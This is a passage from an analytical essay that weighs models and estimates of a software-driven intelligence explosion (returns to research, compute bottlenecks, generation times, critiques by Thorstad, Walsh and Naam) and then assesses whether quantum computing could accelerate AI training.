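For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But because S has doubled, AI supplies that effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

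If r is below 1, the doublings get longer and growth slows, though it never quite stops. If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter by a constant fraction, and their lengths add up to a finite total. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, and S grows without limit as a particular date approaches, just as 1/(10 − t) does near 10. With a first doubling of six months, the model gives these times:

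| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | no finite time |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | no finite time |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have a fixed order of steps and that hardware can only run so fast, so r must eventually fall below 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) suggests treating the infinity as physicists treat infinities in their equations, as a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over before that date. The model could still be right about most of what matters if it failed only after month 38, by which time, with r at 1.2, it predicts a thousandfold improvement in software.

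The model also assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Despite this rapid rise, people still do or closely supervise most of the work, and the number of people doesn't double when the software does.

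### Estimates of r

No company has run its research with AI alone, so researchers can't measure r directly and instead infer it from past data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when software and research effort both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year while research effort grows 2.5-fold, r is log 3 divided by log 2.5, or about 1.2.

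Both of those inputs are plausible, but so are many others. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for the main training stage of small models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a finished model. With the same growth in effort, the lowest estimate gives an r of 0.4, which means that progress fades, and the highest gives an r of 2.5, which means that it explodes.

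Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 studied the history of three subfields of AI research. They measured how much more efficient training had become and used the number of people publishing papers in each subfield as a stand-in for research labor. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three lies entirely above 1.

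Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable. They write r as λ/β, where λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

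A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. This is odd, because models of this kind usually cap λ at 1, on the grounds that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in r, but it makes the timetable look optimistic.

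The estimates could be too high or too low for other reasons, several of which Chan and colleagues list. The data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some algorithms pay off only at large scale. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from added computing power, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training stage, and including these would make r higher. The estimates also measure how cheaply a company can train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how cheaply the company can run one.

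Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that a single r is enough. The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. He notes that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits r in two. Efficiency returns concern how much research each chip can support on tasks that AI can already do, and capability returns concern how quickly the share of tasks it can't do shrinks. Both have to exceed 1 for each improvement to bring a faster one. If only efficiency improves, AI's tasks get done quickly but research is held up until people finish theirs, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

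Tadepalli estimates capability returns using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. From this trend and an assumption about how task lengths are distributed, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. He estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

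The 49 percent figure is close to uninformative, as Tadepalli more or less acknowledges. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies could help narrow the estimate by publishing how much computing power they use to train their models. Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so 49 percent is too high if those shortages matter.

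### When experiments are the scarce input

The simple model includes researchers but omits the experiments that AI research also needs. A company with a fixed stock of chips can't run twice as many experiments just because its workforce has doubled. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, σ is the percentage by which a company that wants the same output raises its ratio of computing power to labor. Above 1, the two inputs replace each other fairly easily. Below 1, each is of little use without the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort F that a company gets from research compute K and labor L:

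F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ sets the weight on compute. Take equal weights, hold compute at 1 and raise labor from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes a simple product of powers, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't even double, and no further amount of labor will make it.

Whitfill and Wu derive two conditions for an explosion that runs on software alone. Labor and compute must be good enough substitutes, with σ above 1, and AI must improve faster than ideas get harder to find. They write the second condition as φ + λ > 1, where φ measures how past progress affects the speed of new progress. Since β is 1 − φ, this is the same as r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, which is harder to meet because only labor's share of research counts. If σ is below 1, research effort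 has an upper limit and an explosion requires φ above 1. They find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then have set off an explosion by themselves.

They then estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so if the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute must be a good substitute for employees. Their estimate of σ is 2.58.

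But the companies' largest models also grew, and an experiment may need to be nearly as large as those models to be informative. If the input is measured in near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute, its price rose faster than salaries did, and companies kept spending a larger share of their money on it, as one would expect if they had no substitute for experiments. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

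So the same 27 yearly observations support an explosion on one reading and rule it out on the other. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the data are rough. They had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, and if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. They also describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but in one of them, which calculates the price of compute differently, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold that separates the two readings.

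The disagreement is over whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this. But some methods behave differently at scale, and nobody has published enough data to settle the question. A shortage of training data could also slow the loop. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, however, models now learn from their own attempts when a program can check the answers, and AI research offers many such quick checks.

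In practice, the stock of chips isn't fixed. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Cunningham and colleagues model the larger loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop fades, but the acceleration would be slower because factories and power stations have to be built first.

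### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra argues that this is a bigger change than it sounds, because AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates for chips and software. If the chip growth rate stays the same, software has to supply all the extra speed. Suppose chips and software each used to contribute one unit of growth. To double the total from two to four, software would have to contribute three units, so software progress would have to triple. If software used to contribute twice as much as chips, it would have to speed up by a factor of 2.5. She gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable range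 and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next, she assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally for software progress. This amounts to using the formula Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt with both exponents set to 0.5. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling software progress takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times the labor.

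Finally, a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies kept up with the growing difficulty by hiring and buying chips. Hiring has not sped up to match the new pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold that pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, researchers must be about ten times as fast as they would be without AI. By this she means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is a bigger gain than having nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

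The argument depends mostly on the second step, which assumes a σ of exactly 1, equal weights and no unusual growth in experiment compute. With a σ of 2 and the same weights, researchers would need to be only 3.3 to 6.1 times as fast to double or triple software progress. With a σ of 0.5, they couldn't quite double it at any speed, so something other than AI labor must have helped. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given it, Cotra's formula would require researchers to be only 2 to 4.5 times as fast, so Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute matters a great deal here. A large speed-up of researchers remains likely, but the tenfold figure comes from one version of the formula.

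Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That condition restates the second premise, and her third step counts against it because it describes a process that needs faster and faster researchers to stay at the same speed.

### Arguments that the loop will fade

The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful argument for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that AI as intelligent as people could design AI somewhat more intelligent than people, and that repeating this step would lead far beyond human intelligence. His argument depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, roughly that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer could then design a successor that is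 10 percent more intelligent again. In support, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in ability was fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person would have invented nothing important.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that one such comparison can't support a rule about every later generation of machines. Turing also worked when the field was new and its great ideas were still undiscovered. If the remaining problems are harder, a designer who is 10 percent better may produce a gain of much less than 10 percent. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

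This is a good objection to the view that an explosion follows automatically, which Good held, but a weaker argument that r is below 1. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. In the simple model, that makes r about 5. Even though ideas became much harder to find, a loop with returns like those would still have exploded. Chips may be an unusually favorable case, though. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply an r well below 1, and AI research could resemble either case.

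Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. Ord explains that such comparisons depend on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises by the same amount every year is multiplying its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Its progress is linear if measured by rating and exponential if measured by odds, and both are reasonable scales. The same problem affects any claim that intelligence is or isn't growing exponentially, including claims by people who expect an intelligence explosion.

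Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used simple arithmetic to argue for diminishing returns in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). If each improvement in an AI is half the size of the one before, the improvements can continue forever, but their total will never reach twice the size of the first. Endless self-improvement therefore doesn't imply unlimited intelligence, a correct point that people who discuss recursive self-improvement often overlook. But Walsh chose the factor of one half as an illustration, and his example is not evidence that AI research follows it.

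Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, reviewed the data available in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive gains in scores bring sharply diminishing benefits, and that merely keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

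Naam presents the strength of the loop using the model built by Cunningham and colleagues, who reach a milder version of the same conclusion. The simple model assumes that better software raises research effort in proportion, and they ask how strong that link is. On their rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9 percent, which would make the loop about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be. That gap is much smaller than Naam's, and they think the figure has been rising lately. In a companion note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

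Part of Naam's case is also out of date. He wrote that there was no sign of acceleration less than six weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. His central claim could still hold, because a feedback loop that is real but too weak to sustain itself should produce a single step up to a faster pace.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* raises another version of the objection, based on friction. It predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that loss and repetition will grow as companies put more agents and computing power on a problem, which amounts to a low λ. This argument revives what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that further progress would become harder as scientists learned more about intelligence.

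People often add that exponential growth in the real world always turns out to be the first half of an S-shaped curve, as when bacteria in a dish double until they run out of food. AI will presumably level off too, but this pattern is little help in predicting when. Ord lists many possible ceilings, including the limits of neural networks, silicon chips, available training data and intelligence itself. A ceiling a little above human ability would keep any intelligence explosion small, while one a millionfold higher would make no practical difference for a long time. The early part of the curve looks much the same in both cases.

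### How long each trip around the loop takes

Ord's main contribution is to notice that the simple model leaves out the time needed to build each new system. The model's equations treat improvement as continuous, as if AI became slightly better at research every second and put the gain to use at once. In reality, a company has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

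He proves that growth reaches a true singularity only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the total gain must have no upper limit. Walsh's example fails the second condition, but the first is harder to meet in practice. If every generation takes six months, AI never reaches a singularity, even if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor than the one before. A fixed gain per generation is enough if the generation times halve every time.

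A round of improvement can take only seconds when an agent rewrites the software that surrounds it, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Developing a new way of printing chips can take decades. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who mention two ways around this delay: improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, and making training itself more efficient. They don't know how much either would help.

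Suppose the floor in the earlier example, with r at 1.2, were three months because every doubling needed a new training run of that length. The doubling time would fall from six months to three over a little more than two years and then stop falling. After that, software would improve 16-fold a year until it met some other limit. Ord thinks a path of this general shape is plausible: exponential growth at human speed, then a period in which the growth rate itself rises as AI takes over the work, then much faster exponential growth, and finally a plateau.

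Acceleration can also end because AI is good at only part of the job. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. If training a model takes two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Further work on that process can then save at most $0.5 million. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. An early growth spurt seems quite likely, because AI currently helps most with tasks that a program can check.

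For the same reasons, no measurement taken now can settle whether an explosion has begun. Ord shows that a singularity depends on how returns behave for as long as AI keeps improving. Unless one already knows the form of the equation, today's returns can't settle the question, because high returns may fall later and low ones may rise. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would look explosive, but the growth rate could keep rising that way forever without a singularity. In their note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham review the possible bottlenecks and find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close.

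A one-time speedup would also matter, even without an explosion. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

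## What quantum computing could add

Supporters of the quantum version of the singularity argument hope that if a shortage of computing power holds back self-improving AI, quantum computers might remove the obstacle. For this to happen, quantum computers would have to be faster than ordinary ones at the calculations AI research needs, and engineers would have to build large enough ones within the few years the argument allows.

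### What a quantum computer does

A qubit that combines the values 0 and 1 is in a superposition. Each value has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability that a measurement will find that value. A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so three qubits have eight, for the strings 000 to 111. A single operation, called a gate, can change all of them.

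A quantum computer can run a calculation on a superposition of every possible input, so people often conclude that it tries every answer at once. But a measurement gives only one result, at random, and destroys the superposition. If a million candidate answers have equal amplitudes and one of them is right, a measurement finds it one time in a million, which is no better than guessing. Measuring many copies of the state would help, but Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, explains that quantum mechanics allows no general way to copy a quantum state.

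Quantum algorithms get around this through interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel. For example, one common gate turns a qubit that is definitely 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and measuring it then is like tossing a coin. Applying the gate again instead of measuring makes the qubit definitely 0 again, whereas a second coin toss would still give a random result. This happens because the two contributions to the amplitude for 1 are +½ and −½, which cancel, while those for 0 are both +½, which add up to 1. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of gates that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up.

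Each kind of problem needs its own fast quantum algorithm, and researchers have found few. Eisert and Preskill (2025) observe in *Mind the gaps* that the known fast algorithms typically solve highly structured problems, while the data in practical machine learning tend to be noisy and have little visible structure.

The 2ⁿ amplitudes are also less useful than they seem, which further weakens Quantum Zeitgeist's argument from the size of the space. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) cites Holevo's bound, a theorem implying that n qubits can store only n ordinary bits of information.

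### Faster search

In 1996, Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm for searching an unsorted list. A classical computer looking for one marked item among N has to check about half of them on average. Grover's algorithm starts by giving every item an amplitude of 1/√N. Each step flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which at first raises the marked item's amplitude by about 2/√N. After about 0.8√N steps, a measurement will almost certainly find the marked item. For a million items, that is about 785 steps instead of 500,000.

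A gain of this kind is called quadratic, and it has to make up for how slowly quantum computers work. Much of the slowness comes from errors. On good present hardware, roughly one two-qubit gate in a thousand goes wrong, which would ruin a calculation of millions of steps. The remedy is to spread each unit of quantum information, a logical qubit, over many physical qubits and keep checking them for signs of error. For the surface code, a leading scheme, Eisert and Preskill give the error rate of a logical operation as about

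0.1 × (p / 0.01)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the error rate of the physical gates and d measures the size of the code. If p is one in a thousand and d is 19, the logical error rate is about 10⁻¹¹. Each logical qubit then needs about 1,000 physical qubits, so a machine with 1,000 logical qubits needs about a million physical ones. The repeated checks also take time.

*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 10¹³ times fewer operations on a quantum computer than on an AI chip. The paper starts from the rental price of a small IBM quantum processor, $1.60 a second, and a speed of about two million operations a second. It assumes that error correction makes this a hundred times slower and, after allowing for gates that run on several qubits at once, arrives at about 10⁵ corrected operations per dollar. An Nvidia H100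 chip rents for $2 to $4 an hour and performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10¹⁸ per dollar.

With this slowdown, a quantum search among N items costs as much as 10¹³ × √N classical steps. A classical search takes about N steps, so the two cost the same when N = 10²⁶, about $100 million each at H100 prices. The quantum search would take about 16 years at that size, because Grover's steps have to run one after another and an error-corrected machine of this kind would run only about 20,000 a second.

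The price is the weakest part of the estimate. It is for a 27-qubit processor, which has far too few qubits to make even one logical qubit of the quality in Eisert and Preskill's example. Nobody therefore knows what a corrected operation will cost. If the slowdown were a thousand times smaller, the break-even point would fall a millionfold, to 10²⁰, which is still far beyond any search AI researchers carry out. The largest search over training settings that Gundlach and colleagues know of involved several hundred experiments. Grover's algorithm can also fail if checking the same item gives slightly different results each time, as it usually does with training runs. Eisert and Preskill think Grover's speed-up may eventually be valuable, but probably not for many decades.

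The same arithmetic works for other algorithms. The table sets all constant factors to 1, as Gundlach and colleagues do, and ignores the extra computation needed for precise answers.

| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size | Size today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching among N training settings | N | √N | 10²⁶ | several hundred |
| Multiplying two N × N matrices | N³ | N² | 10¹³ | about 16,000 |
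| Grouping N data points into clusters | N | log N | 5 × 10¹⁴ | about 10¹³ |

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of training and running a neural network, but the quantum version has no realistic chance of helping at present sizes. Clustering, which AI companies use to remove duplicates and select training data, is more promising. The quantum speedup for clustering is exponential, so even with a 10¹³-fold slowdown, the algorithm would break even at only about fifty times the size of today's largest text collections. If quantum computers come to matter for AI, it will probably be through exponential gains like this one. But the clustering algorithm needs data that fall into clear groups and a form of memory that nobody has built at a useful size.

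### Faster equations

Most of the proposed exponential gains come from HHL, an algorithm for solving linear equations that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. The problem is to find x in Ax = b, where A is a known N × N table of numbers and b is a known list of N numbers. HHL stores b in the amplitudes of about log₂N qubits, so 30 qubits can hold a billion numbers. It then splits b into components along the directions that A only stretches or shrinks, and divides each component by the corresponding stretching factor. The resulting amplitudes are proportional to x. HHL's running time grows with the logarithm of N, whereas a classical computer needs at least N steps just to write down the answer.

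Each step of training a neural network depends nonlinearly on the current weights. In 2024, Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a way to convert training into a set of linear equations. They approximate each step by a polynomial in the weights, which contains terms such as w₁² and w₁w₂. Treating each of these products as a separate unknown makes the equations linear. They then combine all the training steps into one system and solve it in a single calculation. With products of up to three weights, a network with d weights has about d³ unknowns per step. That would be impractical on a classical computer, but the quantum algorithm depends on the logarithm of d³, which is only three times the logarithm of d.

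Three problems reduce the gain, and the first is loading data. Training data are stored in ordinary memory, and loading N numbers one by one takes N steps, which cancels the advantage. Many proposals therefore assume quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would look up many entries in superposition. Gundlach and colleagues describe a design that needs only a few active gates for each lookup, but it still needs about N passive gates, and correcting their errors would again take work proportional to N. Zhao and colleagues add that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM working could often solve the original problem directly.

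Reading out the answer is just as difficult. HHL leaves the trained weights in the amplitudes of a quantum state, and each measurement yields one sample and destroys the state. Recovering all d weights to accuracy ε takes at least on the order of d/ε² runs of the whole calculation, or about ten billion for a network with a million weights and an accuracy of 1 percent. HHL is much more attractive when the user wants a single summary of the solution, such as the total heat an electrical network gives off.

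The remaining problem is that better classical algorithms can remove a quantum computer's apparent advantage. Several quantum algorithms seemed exponentially faster only because researchers assumed a convenient form of access to the data for the quantum computer but not for the classical one. In 2019, Ewin Tang published a classical algorithm for recommending products that used comparable access and removed the exponential gap. Others then removed similar gaps for a broad class of linear algebra problems, a process called dequantization.

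Skeptics sometimes overstate these results. Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, points out that they reduce the quantum gain from exponential to polynomial, which can still be large. The dequantized algorithms also seem to be slower in practice than ordinary classical methods that work with the data directly. A quantum computer might therefore beat the methods people use, but nobody will know without large, fast machines and a working QRAM. Kerenidis works for the company Quantum Signals as well as the French national research center, but both points are fair.

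### A full costing

In November 2026, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues estimated how long Liu's method would take from start to finish in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*. They calculated how large an image-recognition network would have to be for a quantum computer to finish 100 training steps before a classical one. In the main calculation, they assumed that only 100 weights would matter in the answer, however large the network was.

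If we count only the time to solve the equations, the quantum computer becomes faster than a classical one at about 1,000 weights, where the solution takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 30 years. Including the time for loading and readout raises the break-even point to about a million weights and 10¹⁹ seconds, mostly because of readout. With the chosen method, recovering 100 weights with an error of 1 percent takes 100³/0.01², or ten billion, runs.

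Even these results are too favorable to the quantum computer, because in both comparisons the classical computer has to solve the same inflated set of equations, which ordinary training doesn't require. When Wolf and colleagues compared the quantum method with ordinary training, the break-even point rose to about 10²¹ weights. Across their assumptions, the quantum method needed more than 10²⁰ weights and more than 10¹⁹ seconds before it had an advantage.

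The universe is about 4.35 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so 10¹⁹ seconds is about 23 times its age. A network with 10²⁰ weights would be about 150 million times the size of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model from 2024.

The exponential gain also disappears in the full comparison, because a classical computer first has to calculate a gradient to set up the equations. The gradient measures how the error changes with each weight, and the work of calculating it grows in proportion to the number of weights, as in ordinary training. The quantum method needs one gradient calculation for every 100 training steps, while ordinary training needs 100. The quantum method could therefore be at most about 100 times as fast, however large the network.

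Some of the study's assumptions understate classical or quantum performance. Its classical computer performs only 10⁹ operations a second, about two million times fewer than the peak rate of one H100. Wolf and colleagues also estimated the resources for an older version of the quantum equation solver, because nobody has published a full error-corrected resource estimate for the newer one that Liu's method calls for. A solver a million times faster would lower the break-even size by a factor of about a million, but replacing the slow classical processor with a single H100 would raise it again by about the same factor.

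Wolf and colleagues say that running the work in parallel could drastically reduce the computing times. The ten billion runs are independent, so ten billion quantum computers could share them. By the study's formulas, however, each run would still take centuries, and a faster classical computer would only move the break-even point to larger networks.

The other assumptions mostly favor the quantum computer. Its logical gates take 10 nanoseconds, about 5,000 times faster than Gundlach and colleagues assume. Training must be stable enough that small errors always die away, which isn't guaranteed in real networks. Only 100 of the network's weights matter, so it isn't really a large network. When Wolf and colleagues assumed instead that a tenth of the weights mattered, the quantum computer didn't catch up with ordinary training at any size.

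This estimate is for one method, and a better method could change it. But Liu's proposal is the most explicit claim of an exponential gain for the whole of training, and a realistic estimate of the resources it needs puts it many orders of magnitude beyond what is feasible.

### Quantum neural networks

Another approach replaces the ordinary neural network with a quantum neural network, which is a sequence of quantum gates with adjustable settings. A classical computer measures how well the circuit does on a task and adjusts the settings, much as an ordinary training program adjusts weights. The settings are ordinary numbers from the start, so there is no need to extract millions of weights from a quantum state.

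Training fails for a different reason. In a typical large circuit with random initial settings, changing any one setting makes almost no difference to the result. Researchers call this a barren plateau because training works by following a slope downhill, and here the ground is almost flat in every direction. The effect gets exponentially worse as qubits are added. Suppose the variance of the slope halves with each extra qubit. With 50 qubits, a typical slope is then about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and telling it apart from zero takes about 10¹⁵ measurements. At a million measurements a second, a single adjustment would take more than 30 years.

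Circuits with a simpler structure can avoid the plateau, but that simplicity often lets a classical computer simulate them. Kerenidis gives the example of quantum convolutional networks, which are modeled on a standard design for recognizing images. They train well and looked promising for years, until researchers showed that classical computers could simulate them efficiently and that the earlier successes came from easy test data. *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off among what a circuit can express, how easily it trains and how hard it is to simulate as a central unsolved problem of the field.

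Kerenidis proposes a design intended to avoid the trade-off. Its slopes shrink only polynomially as the circuit grows, and a tunable number of particles controls how hard the circuit is to simulate. With 120 particles, the best known classical method would answer less than one query a second, even using an entire exascale supercomputer, which does 10¹⁸ operations a second. Kerenidis says this doesn't make the circuit useful. A function can be extremely hard to compute and still have nothing to do with language, images or anything else people want to predict, so researchers will have to test the design on real tasks.

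*Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that no existing quantum computer can run the proposed quantum neural networks for practical learning, and that researchers simulate most of them on classical machines. Most published results are therefore expectations about what the networks might do later. Gundlach and colleagues cite benchmarks in which many of these networks showed no advantage over classical ones.

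Quantum machine learning could still surprise theorists. Neural networks became successful through experiments, and theorists still can't fully explain why they work so well. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) compares quantum machine learning to the early days of neural networks, when researchers lacked the computing power to test their ideas and had to rely on proofs about simplified cases. The comparison is reasonable, and it is a reason to build the machines and test them, but it gives no grounds for expecting a particular result by 2030.

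### Where quantum computers do have an advantage

Zhao and colleagues have the strongest theoretical result in favor of quantum machine learning. They prove that a small quantum computer can perform certain learning tasks that would require an exponentially larger classical machine. Their technique, quantum oracle sketching, avoids QRAM. The computer receives one data sample at a time, uses it to make a small change to a quantum state, and discards it. Together, these changes approximate the superposed access to the data that algorithms like HHL need. A separate measurement technique then extracts a compact classical model without reading out the full state.

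The proof covers solving linear equations, sorting items into two classes, and reducing many variables to a few. It doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about the limits of classical algorithms, which is rare in this field. Zhao and colleagues also simulated the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, it matched the accuracy of classical methods that used 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory.

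However, the advantage is in memory, which these tasks do not lack. For data with D features, the theorem rules out classical machines that store fewer than about D^0.99 numbers. With a million features, that is roughly 900,000 numbers, or a few megabytes, which any phone can hold. The quantum computer still has to process a number of samples roughly proportional to the size of the data set, so it saves no time on a problem that fits in classical memory. The classifier in the proof is also far simpler than a language model, since it only draws a single flat boundary between two classes. The result does not speed up the training of large neural networks, but it could matter for data streams too large to store, such as those from particle colliders.

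Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google, used a physical 68-qubit quantum processor to learn a probability distribution from examples and then generate new samples from it. Generating these samples is beyond classical computers under standard assumptions, and the quantum processor did better than the available classical models despite its errors. They call this generative quantum advantage because the processor, like a language model, produces new samples from a learned pattern.

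But in this experiment a classical computer could do the training efficiently, and the quantum processor was needed only to generate samples. The singularity argument depends on a quantum computer that trains AI faster. Huang and colleagues also chose distributions that come from quantum circuits because those are hard to sample classically. Classical models already generate ordinary text and images very well, and neither comes from quantum circuits.

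Zhang and Kamenev (2025), in *How to Train Your Dragon*, used quantum hardware to train a neural network to recognize handwritten digits. They ran 160 of the network's units on a D-Wave annealer, a special-purpose device whose qubits settle into low-energy arrangements. For each training image, the annealer quickly found many arrangements that gave the wrong digit, and the training program then changed the weights to make all of them less likely at once. After 13 passes through 1,000 training images, the network recognized 92 of 100 test images.

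The researchers measured how fast the error fell with the number of passes through the data. The error was proportional to the number of passes raised to the power −1.01 with the annealer, and to the power −0.78 with standard training. They estimate that a standard run of 100 to 500 passes takes three to four times the resources the annealer needs to reach the same error. But counting passes leaves out how long each one takes, and the annealer draws 20 arrangements for every update. The network also has only about 99,000 weights, and classical computers solved digit recognition decades ago. The experiment justifies trying a larger network, but it doesn't show that the annealer saves time or money even on this one.

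### Help by way of chemistry

Quantum computers could help AI without training it. Electrons in molecules and materials obey quantum mechanics, and the number of quantities needed to describe them grows exponentially with the number of particles. A quantum computer can represent these particles directly. Schiffer expects quantum simulations to replace many slow laboratory experiments and shorten research and development in chemistry and materials. Better materials could eventually lead to better computer chips, which would support the slower version of the intelligence explosion in which AI improves chip technology as well as software.

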